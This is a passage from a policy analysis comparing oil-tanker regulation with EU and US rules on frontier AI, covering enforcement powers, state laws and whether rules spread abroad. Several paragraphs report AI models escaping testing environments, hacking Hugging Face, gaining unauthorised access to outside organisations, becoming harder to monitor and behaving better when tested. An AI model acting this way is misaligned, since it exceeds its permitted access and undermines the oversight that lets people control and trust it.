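The record up to April 2025 fits this account fairly well. The IMO approved a carbon price fifteen months after the EU began charging ships for their emissions, and the growing number of separate schemes gave shipowners a reason to want a single global price. The timing is weak evidence, though, because Pacific island states, which had no ports that mattered to the industry, had also campaigned for a price for years.

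The October 2025 shipping dispute is harder to fit into this pattern because another power also issued an ultimatum. In the aviation dispute, foreign governments had threatened the EU, which retreated. This time, the United States threatened every country that might vote yes. The EU kept its charges, but it could not protect smaller countries from American tariffs or visa rules, or keep all of its own members united.

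The United States also had more reason to block the framework than it had to block the hull rules. It could opt out of the hull rules and let other countries adopt them, since its own law governed tankers in its ports. Opting out of a carbon price would have achieved much less, because foreign ships carry most American seaborne trade and their flag states would still have made them pay.

Europe also had less leverage this time. The EU closed its ports to single-hull tankers, but it lets in ships that burn dirty fuel if their owners pay. Owners can also burn cleaner fuel on European voyages and cheaper fuel on the rest, whereas they couldn't change a tanker's hull between voyages. A ship that trades only between Brazil and China pays Europe nothing, so its owner and flag state lose little if the IMO fails to agree on a global rule.

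Shipping companies that trade with Europe wanted the IMO to succeed. Before the December session, 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on a workable global framework (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, 2026). The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents owners and operators, wants the eventual IMO measure to replace regional charges so that nobody pays twice for the same emissions (Ship & Bunker, *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). In 2001, similar support helped the IMO reach agreement within about a year of the Commission's proposal.

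The EU could still increase the pressure. Under its emissions trading law, if the IMO has not adopted a global market-based measure by 2028, the Commission must consider charging for more than half of the emissions on voyages between Europe and other regions. That would cover more of the industry's emissions, but it would also be close to the aviation policy that provoked threats of sanctions.

### The cases side by side

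The table compares these campaigns with the tanker rules. The successful campaigns did not reliably follow disasters, since the United States had a string of spills behind its demands in 1978, while the sulphur cap came without any single accident. Industry support was not enough to secure the Net-Zero Framework. Failure matches opposition from a great power most closely, but the two campaigns that met such opposition were also the only two that sought to charge companies every year for their carbon emissions. With so few cases, nobody can tell how much of the failure was due to the opposition and how much to the charges.

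| Campaign | Visible disaster | Enforceable point of entry | Cost | Industry support for one global rule | Opposition from a great power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker conference, 1978 | Yes, a run of spills | Ports | High for refits of old ships | Unclear | No, the United States led | Compromise without double bottoms |
| Double hulls, 1992 | Exxon Valdez | Ports, where inspectors can check the hull | About 10 cents a barrel | Partial, as owners wanted the mid-deck allowed | No, the United States led | World rule, with the mid-deck allowed |
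| Faster phase-outs, 2001 and 2003 | Erika and Prestige | Ports | Lost working years for newer ships | Yes, though owners wanted later dates | Limited, as Russia objected to early port bans but joined the consensus | World rules, with extensions |
| Sulphur cap, 2008 | No | Ports, though owners can switch fuel at sea | Dearer fuel and refinery upgrades | Divided, with Intertanko in favour | No, the United States was in favour | World rule, from 2020 |
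| Ballast water, 2004 onward | No | Ports | Treatment equipment for each ship | Little sign of it early on | The United States kept its own system | Two similar standards |
| Aviation emissions, 2012–2016 | No | Airports | Allowances for every tonne | Airlines sued over the EU charge | Yes, the United States and China | Weaker world scheme |
| Carbon from ships, 2025–2026 | No | Ports, but a ship can enter if the owner pays | Up to $380 a tonne, on more tonnes each year | Strong | Yes, the United States, with Russia and Saudi Arabia | No rule yet |

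## Which EU and US rules on frontier AI could play the part of the tanker laws?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As of early December 2026, the EU's AI Act was the only EU or US law written for these models under which a government could try to take one off the market. California's law relied on fines, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect in January 2027. Bills in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models, but none had passed.

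The American tanker law of 1990 required double hulls, a design feature that inspectors could check. Most of the AI rules in force instead require companies to follow a process and disclose what they did. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will find and control the dangers of its models. None of these AI laws requires the model itself to have a specific feature, partly because nobody has found one that would protect against AI's dangers as a double hull protects against oil spills.

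### What the EU demands

The AI Act, passed in 2024, mostly regulates particular uses of AI. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications. The Act also places separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and the heaviest are for makers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

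Article 55 gives the makers of these models four duties:

- *Evaluation.* They must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

- *Risk mitigation.* They must assess and reduce the risks that the model could pose across the EU.

- *Incident reports.* They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules.

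- *Security.* They must protect the model, and the equipment it runs on, against theft and attack.

The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, just as a port rule covers foreign ships that use the port.

The Act does not set a limit on acceptable risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it meets its duties in another way. Under the Code's safety chapter, a company writes a framework covering four dangers: help with making weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, tests the model against those levels, and reports the results to the AI Office when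 it releases the model. If the risk is above the accepted level, the company must not go ahead.

The company sets the level itself, although the AI Office can challenge it. The tanker equivalent would be to let each owner choose the width of the space between the hulls and then explain the choice to an inspector. Shipping does have a similar rule, the International Safety Management Code, which has required tanker companies to write and follow a safety management system since 1998, but it applies in addition to the hull rules.

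### What the Commission can do about a breach

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has four main powers, which Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, summarises:

1. *Request information.* The Commission can fine a company for refusing, even if the company has broken no other rule.

2. *Evaluate the model.* A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how a company must give access to its model and how the Commission chooses independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

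3. *Restrict the model.* Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

4. *Fine the company.* The limit is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, which is 3 percent of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3 percent would be €3 million, so the €15 million limit would apply instead.

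Withdrawal of a model under Article 93 is the closest match to a closed port, but it works differently. OPA 90 barred single-hull tankers from American waters on dates that their owners could look up years ahead, and nobody had to prove that a ship was dangerous. The Commission, by contrast, has to build a case against a particular model. It then requests withdrawal and can fine a company that refuses, whereas a port state can keep the ship out itself.

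### How far the Commission has gone

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose models. Makers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

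Two incidents over the summer had made these questions urgent. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

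OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the first requests covered, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The European Commission says that on 9 October its panel of independent scientists held a special meeting about loss of control.

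In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission had publicly used only its power to request information, and had announced no model evaluations, restrictions or fines under these rules. Four months of enforcement is too short to show reluctance, but some observers are impatient. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with the remaining powers. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report, because the most demanding duties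 rely on the companies' own declarations.

The Commission may also lack authority over the incidents that prompted its questions. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this puts the escapes outside its scope. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the cases a first test of enforcement. The EU faced a similar gap in 2002, when a port ban could not have stopped the Prestige because the tanker was only passing its coast. Likewise, a model under test in California is not yet on the EU market, even if it breaks into a computer in Europe.

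The lawyers' argument is weaker for a company that already sells models with systemic risk in the EU, because the company has continuing duties to assess their risks and keep them secure. The argument is stronger for a new model that nobody outside the company has used. No court has ruled on the question.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it.

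Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The news site The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the state had already opened registration for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This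 ban was the part of the law most like closing a port to a tanker, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for an American state. These audits resemble the surveys that classification societies carry out on ships, although surveyors check ships against detailed technical rules.

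Fines on this scale are small for the companies involved. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. It may worry more about bad publicity, or about a lawsuit that uses its own published framework as evidence.

The EU and California also define incidents differently. Suppose a model under test breaks into another company's servers, and nobody is hurt. If the Act covers models under test, the developer has five days under the EU's Code of Practice to report a serious cybersecurity breach. In California, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the developer would probably not have to report it.

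### Bills in Congress and promises to the White House

Congress has so far passed no law that sets safety rules for frontier models, and the federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

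*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models.

The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to test models. The July version, which Trahan sponsored with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have required annual audits, registration and public reports on new models, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). That version also counted any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas California counts it only if somebody is hurt.

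Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the proposal closest to closing a port to tankers, because it would require companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. It too would leave the testing to independent organisations.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. The law would therefore reach some models that the EU may not be able to regulate. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research.

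The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Fear of liability under OPA 90 probably did more than its hull rule to reduce spills in the early 1990s.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. The IMO's hull amendments took about as long to enter into force, but a tanker lasts 25 years, while AI companies replace their best models within months. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem.

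Congress has also debated whether a federal law should override state laws, the way federal law displaced Washington State's tanker rules in 2000. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework proposed until then, but thought it would do more harm than good because of the override. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also aimed for uniform national standards, to avoid what its sponsors called a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

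None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Developers would therefore face different rules in different states, the outcome that the Supreme Court prevented for tankers.

All three proposals are some way from becoming law. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, which should help, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

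### The rules beside a closed port

| Rule | Trigger | Strongest sanction | Status in early December 2026 | Nearest tanker equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Offering a model with systemic risk in the EU, presumed above 10^25 operations | Request to withdraw the model, backed by fines of up to 3% of world turnover | In force, with only information requests used | Port state that can exclude a ship after inspecting it, but has no fixed hull standard |
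| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | In force | Company safety plans and accident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | From January 2027 | Company safety plans and accident reports |
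| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developer | No power to block a model | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yearly surveys by a classification society |
| White House accord | Signing it | None | Voluntary | Voluntary ship inspections for oil companies |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Advanced model | Government blocks a dangerous model | Proposed | Detention of a dangerous ship |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | No release without approval | Proposed | Port closed to any tanker without prior clearance |
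| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Government blocks or halts the model | Discussion draft | Closed port, with the hull standard still to be written |

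## Would access to the European or American market carry AI rules abroad, as port access did?

A company that sells an AI model in the EU has to follow the EU's rules there. It doesn't have to follow them for customers in Kenya or Peru, but it may do so anyway if running one version is cheaper than running two. This is called de facto diffusion, and it happened often with tanker rules. Owners who ordered double-hulled ships to reach American ports then used those ships everywhere.

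Whether market access would carry AI rules abroad depends mostly on what the rules require. Companies seem to write one set of safety documents for all their markets, but they change, delay or withhold products in particular countries. A rule about how a company trains its models would be the hardest to confine to one market, but the laws now in force include almost no such rules.

### A forecast from 2022

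In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung tried to predict which parts of the EU's AI Act would spread beyond the EU. They worked from the European Commission's April 2021 draft, which had no rules for general-purpose models, and published three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Siegmann and Anderljung describe two decisions a company makes. It first decides whether the EU market is worth the cost of complying. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a different one for other countries. They call the point in production where the two versions separate a "fork". A late fork is cheap, as when Tesla used a software update to limit its Autopilot system in Europe after a rule change there and left its cars elsewhere alone. An early fork is expensive because the company needs different data and a second round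 of training.

They expected the Act's rules on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to spread, mainly for products that companies already design for the whole world, such as medical devices. Much of the cost of complying with these rules is fixed. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A company that has paid for one can use it in other countries at little extra cost.

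Liability could also help carry EU rules abroad. If a company found a fault while testing for the EU, an American court might later ask why it had not fixed the same fault at home. Siegmann and Anderljung admitted that this risk could instead lead a company to separate its European and American products, so that a fault in one would not be evidence of a fault in the other.

They expected much less from the Act's bans, since a company can obey a ban by not selling the product in Europe. A notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot would probably spread only if customers elsewhere came to expect it, because a website can show it just to European visitors. Credit scoring was unlikely to change abroad, because lenders already use national systems.

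The forecast was more cautious about the large general models that other companies build on. According to the forecast, their developers might comply worldwide if the rules forced changes to training. Customers could also press for compliance. A firm that builds hiring software on someone else's model needs that model to meet the EU's standards, and may require this in its contract. But if a filter or a little extra training at the end were enough to comply, the developer could leave the original model unchanged.

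Only part of this forecast has been tested. The EU added its rules for general-purpose models after the forecast appeared, and some of the duties on high-risk uses have not begun. For instance, the duty to assess how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights applies only from 2 December 2027, according to Uuk.

### Three kinds of duty

Bradford's five conditions for the Brussels effect lead to a fairly clear answer for tankers. For AI, the answer depends on whether a duty covers how a company trains, tests and secures a model, what it must document and which incidents it must report, or how its product treats users.

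| Bradford's condition | Training, testing and security | Documents and incident reports | Behaviour towards users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | Matters a lot, because compliance can be expensive | Matters little, because compliance is cheap | Matters a lot for consumer products |
| Regulatory capacity | Unproven, since officials depend on developers for access | Fairly good, since a missing report is easy to notice | Good, since anyone can try the product |
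| Preference for strict rules | Present, but each company sets its own level of acceptable risk | Present in both the EU and California | Present, especially on privacy |
| Inelastic targets | Customers stay in Europe, but training can happen anywhere | Strong while the company sells in the EU | Strong, though some users can disguise where they are |
| Non-divisibility | High if the duty changes the trained model, low if a filter is enough | High, since two frameworks cost more than one | Low, since a company can switch features by country |

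Market access gives the EU less leverage over AI companies than it might seem. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU accounts for 5 to 20 percent of world spending on AI. A large company would be reluctant to lose that market, but would not accept every possible cost to keep it.

The bottom row matters most. A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, and a developer can serve customers in every country from copies of the same file. If the developer tests the file for dangerous knowledge of biology, the result applies in Nairobi as well as in Paris. Protecting the file from theft protects everyone a thief might have harmed. These measures are therefore harder to limit to one market than changes to a fleet of tankers.

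However, many safeguards are separate from the file. A developer can run a second program that screens questions and answers, and set it differently for each customer. Companies already distinguish between customers, and in early 2026 they released several models, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. They can vary safeguards and access by country in the same way.

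Suppose a developer's annual profit from a model, before training costs, is $450 million in the EU and $2.55 billion elsewhere. A new EU rule requires the developer to remove an ability from the model. If it removes the ability everywhere at the next training run, it loses the business outside the EU that depended on that ability. If it trains a second model for the EU, it pays $500 million. If it leaves the EU, it loses $450 million.

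If 2 percent of the developer's profit outside Europe depends on the ability, removing it everywhere costs $51 million, and the European rule becomes a world rule in practice. Above about 18 percent, the developer does best by leaving Europe; at 20 percent, for example, removing the ability everywhere would cost $510 million. Training a second model is never the cheapest choice at these prices, but it often would be if training cost $100 million.

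Now suppose the EU accepts a filter for European users that costs $5 million a year. The filter is the cheapest option in both cases, and nothing changes for users elsewhere. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the form of a rule can matter more than its strictness. Shipowners could not change a tanker's hull only for its voyages to Europe or America.

### Who signed the Code, and what it changed

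The EU's Code of Practice was the first chance to see how developers would respond. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) later listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic and the French developer Mistral.

Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice for AI developers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

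Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It seems to have found the safety chapter the easiest to accept. That chapter mostly covers processes that leading developers already had, whereas copyright rules affect the data a company trains on.

Signing the Code may not have changed much. Anthropic said it signed because the Code advanced principles it had long championed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists one published safety framework each for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic's version dates from May 2025 and OpenAI's from April, before the Commission published the Code in July. Meta, which would not sign, published an updated framework four days after the Code came out.

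So these companies do publish one framework for the whole world, as Bradford's theory would predict, but the Code cannot have been the original reason. When they wrote their first frameworks, the EU's law was on its way, and so were voluntary promises that governments had asked for. The Code could have influenced the later versions from xAI (August 2025) and Google (September 2025).

California's law prompted a clearer change. Anthropic published a compliance plan on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, and was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of the AI system. Anthropic uses it for the California law "and other regulatory requirements", and keeps its older safety policy as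 a separate, voluntary document that may go further than the law. One would expect a company to use the same legal document for several governments when writing a second would save it nothing.

The Code has also had some influence through people who help developers write these documents. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published a template called *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter. Any developer in the world may copy the template, and a company that does so adopts European ideas about risk management, perhaps without selling anything in Europe.

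### Products that arrived late or not at all

Product releases give less support to the Brussels effect. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the British research centre GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11 percent of these models later in the EU than in the United States, or withheld them there, compared with 7 percent in the UK. For Meta, the figures were about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

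The researchers looked for the main cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases. They attributed 56 to regulation, though tentatively, because they had only public sources. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained on personal data. There were more problems with images, audio and video than with text.

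The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed model releases. Their data ends before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so little can be inferred from it about the effects of enforcement. Delays have become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies did not hold back any publicly released model from the EU or the UK. The researchers suggest this is because companies now have better compliance departments and regulators have made the data rules clearer.

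One of the delays shows how a rule can affect a product without affecting the model behind it. Anthropic released the web app for Claude 3 Opus, which ranked highest on one capability index at the time, 71 days later in the EU than in the United States. But software developers in the EU could build on the model from the day it launched.

Meta has withheld some AI products from Europe as well as delaying others. It released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, and brought its chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram to the EU 18 months after the United States. It had earlier withheld a model that handled images and sound as well as text, and blamed Europe's "unpredictable" regulation. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reported that Meta was selling its smart glasses in Europe without their AI features. In response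 to such complaints, the consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb said developers should make products that protect their customers.

Companies that want looser rules have an incentive to blame them for delays that may also have other causes, and Meta organised an open letter asking the EU to modernise its data law. John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, still thinks the rules cause delays. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, quotes him urging policymakers to count delays as a drawback when they write AI rules.

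Other duties on products are too recent to judge. About 190 organisations had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Stan (2026) reported in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* that on 31 August the Commission put ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, with four months to comply. If OpenAI makes changes only for European users, that will be slight evidence that companies will split their products by market.

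### Chinese and open-weight developers

The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison showed no published safety framework for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, another Chinese developer. These companies may still do safety work in private, but outsiders cannot use it as evidence that European rules have affected them.

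Some researchers expect models to face both legal systems. *EADC* (2026), a test of how well language models follow the law, covers both Chinese and EU rules, and gives as one reason that EU rules can be a barrier to entering the market. But a model tested against EU law need not follow it everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that many companies already make separate products for China, which makes it cheap to maintain separate Chinese and European versions.

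Open-weight models pose a different problem because anyone can download and run them. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) describes one possible future in which open-weight developers gradually adopt fairly responsible release practices because they care about their reputation and want access to the European market. Llama 4 is a small piece of evidence against this scenario, since Meta was worried about European rules and responded by excluding Europe.

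### What an inspector can check

A port inspector can check whether a tanker has a double hull by looking at the ship or at its certificates, which are based on a surveyor's measurements of the steel. An official who wants to know whether an AI model is safe has to rely on tests, usually run by the developer.

The tests can mislead even if the developer is honest. They may miss an ability that a determined user would find a month later, and a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. And while a tanker keeps its second hull between inspections, the developer can change the screening program overnight, so the product European customers use in March may not be the one officials examined in January.

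So far the Commission has only asked questions. The first set went to more than 30 companies, according to Stan. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November wanted officials to be able to verify, in particular, companies' claims about how much computing power they use and what their evaluations found.

Authorities can also get access to an AI model late, whereas port inspectors meet a ship on the day it arrives. The EU's cybersecurity agency got to use Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

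This makes AI rules less likely to spread abroad, as well as harder to enforce. Charterers, insurers and second-hand buyers could all see whether a tanker had a double hull, so an owner who paid for one could earn some of the money back outside America and Europe. A customer in Kenya cannot see whether a developer tested its model thoroughly, and is unlikely to pay extra for thorough testing. The exception is a business that needs a compliant model because it sells on to Europe.

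A port ban influenced shipowners because they ordered ships to last decades, but a leading model stays ahead for only months. Claude 3 Opus launched 71 days late in Europe, which would be two fifths of a six-month lead. Developers therefore have strong reasons both to settle compliance quickly and to launch elsewhere first. Regulators have no old fleet to phase out, so a good rule could cover nearly all leading models within a year or so.

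Some models never enter the European market. A developer can use a model for its own research and never sell it, much as a tanker can trade only between other countries' ports. Nobody can keep an open-weight model out of the market once people have downloaded it, either.

The other big difference is the role of the developers' home government. The United States and the EU used their ports to regulate ships that mostly flew other flags. In AI, American law reaches the leading American developers at home, whatever market they sell to, while the EU regulates mainly foreign firms. In 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to pull its widely available Fable model and its restricted Mythos model, and GovAI concluded that American national security policy might now hinder European access more than regulation does. Tanker regulation faced no similar obstacle, since Panama never stopped tankers flying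 its flag from sailing to Rotterdam.

American law could therefore spread further than European law, because a developer cannot escape it by leaving one market. But the federal government has not used that power to set safety standards, and it has opposed the states that tried to set them, according to CSIS.

### One release, step by step

A hypothetical Californian company with $20 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and five times California's. It has signed the whole Code of Practice and releases the model in stages during the last months of 2026.

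*Inside the company.* Engineers finish the training and start using the model to write code. California's law regulates this use lightly. The company's published framework must address risks from internal use, and the company must send the state summaries of its assessments. It is disputed whether the AI Act covers internal use. But by signing the Code, the company has promised to base decisions about both development and release on whether the risks are acceptable.

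The company lets twenty American firms use the model, and California's law now requires it to publish its report. It has not offered the model in the EU, so its duties under EU law have probably not begun.

*General release.* The company opens the model to the public in the United States and the EU. All four duties under Article 55 now apply, and the company sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks. European users must also be able to tell when they are dealing with AI. Users in Texas have no such right under EU law, and the company decides whether to give them the same notice.

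*Countries without frontier rules.* On the same day, the company releases the model in Kenya. Neither EU nor California law regulates that sale itself. Kenyan users get the same trained model and benefit from its testing and security. They can also read the framework the company published for California. But their government gets no confidential report and cannot demand one.

A year later the company publishes the model's weights for free download. It still has duties in the EU if it offers the model there, but in practice neither law reaches somebody outside Europe who downloads a copy and strips out its safeguards.

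| Step | Brussels | Sacramento | What other countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Disputed under the Act, partly covered by the Code | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Nothing directly |
| Selected American partners | Probably nothing yet | Public report on the model | The report, if they read it |
| General release | Article 55 duties and notices to users | No further report | The tested and secured model, and notices if the company chooses |
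| Sale in Kenya | Nothing for that sale | Nothing for that sale | The same |
| Free download | Duties on the developer if it offers the model in the EU | Duties on the developer | Copies that anyone can alter |

Kenya benefits mostly because the company has only one file. Kenyans gain from the AI Act only if it made the company test more thoroughly. Anthropic's explanation for signing suggests that the company would have run the same tests anyway.

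### Will companies follow, split or leave?

Those who expect a Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad, argue that running several versions of a product is costly. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares the AI Act with two sets of voluntary standards, says the Act's requirements spread through firms that adopt the strictest rules they face, but it takes this claim from earlier work and does not measure the effect. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, points to the EU's data protection law, whose fines were large enough to get the attention of company boards.

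The data protection law is a mixed precedent, however. Siegmann and Anderljung describe how it changed companies' practices in several countries outside Europe, but it also caused most of the delays that GovAI found. Companies can evidently follow parts of a European rule abroad and still hold back products in Europe.

By contrast, Engler's *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published by Brookings, predicted a limited effect. Engler thought that a platform such as LinkedIn, which uses one set of algorithms across many countries, would probably follow the Act everywhere. Engler was more hopeful than Siegmann and Anderljung about notices to users, but did not expect the Act as a whole to set the global standard.

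Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament doubt Europe can shape AI at all, since most leading developers are outside it. The tanker laws suggest that this is too pessimistic, because most of the ships were foreign too, though the foreign AI firms have a much stronger government behind them than the shipowners did.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes another possibility, in which the Act is one of several approaches and governments learn from each other without any one approach prevailing. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, came close to this view in September when she told Axios that, in practice, the differences between European and American protections "are not so big." If she is right, the Brussels effect would change little, because a rule can only change behaviour abroad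 where it requires more than companies already have to do.

A better test would come if the Commission found a serious flaw in a model and told the company to reduce the risk. The company could retrain the model, which would probably fix the flaw for everyone, or add a filter for European users, which would leave it in place elsewhere. If the company chose the filter and somebody got hurt, it would have to explain to an American court why it had protected only Europeans.

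## Could a national AI rule become an international standard?

A company that applies European AI rules to its customers in Kenya can stop whenever it likes. De jure diffusion, in which other governments or an international body write a rule into law, takes that choice away. The tanker laws got this far because they reached the IMO with a lot in their favour:

- *A standing body with a treaty it could amend.* The MEPC could have a change to MARPOL in force sixteen months after adopting it.

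- *A draft text.* The United States arrived in 1990 with a law requiring double hulls. The EU later arrived with retirement dates for each category of ship.

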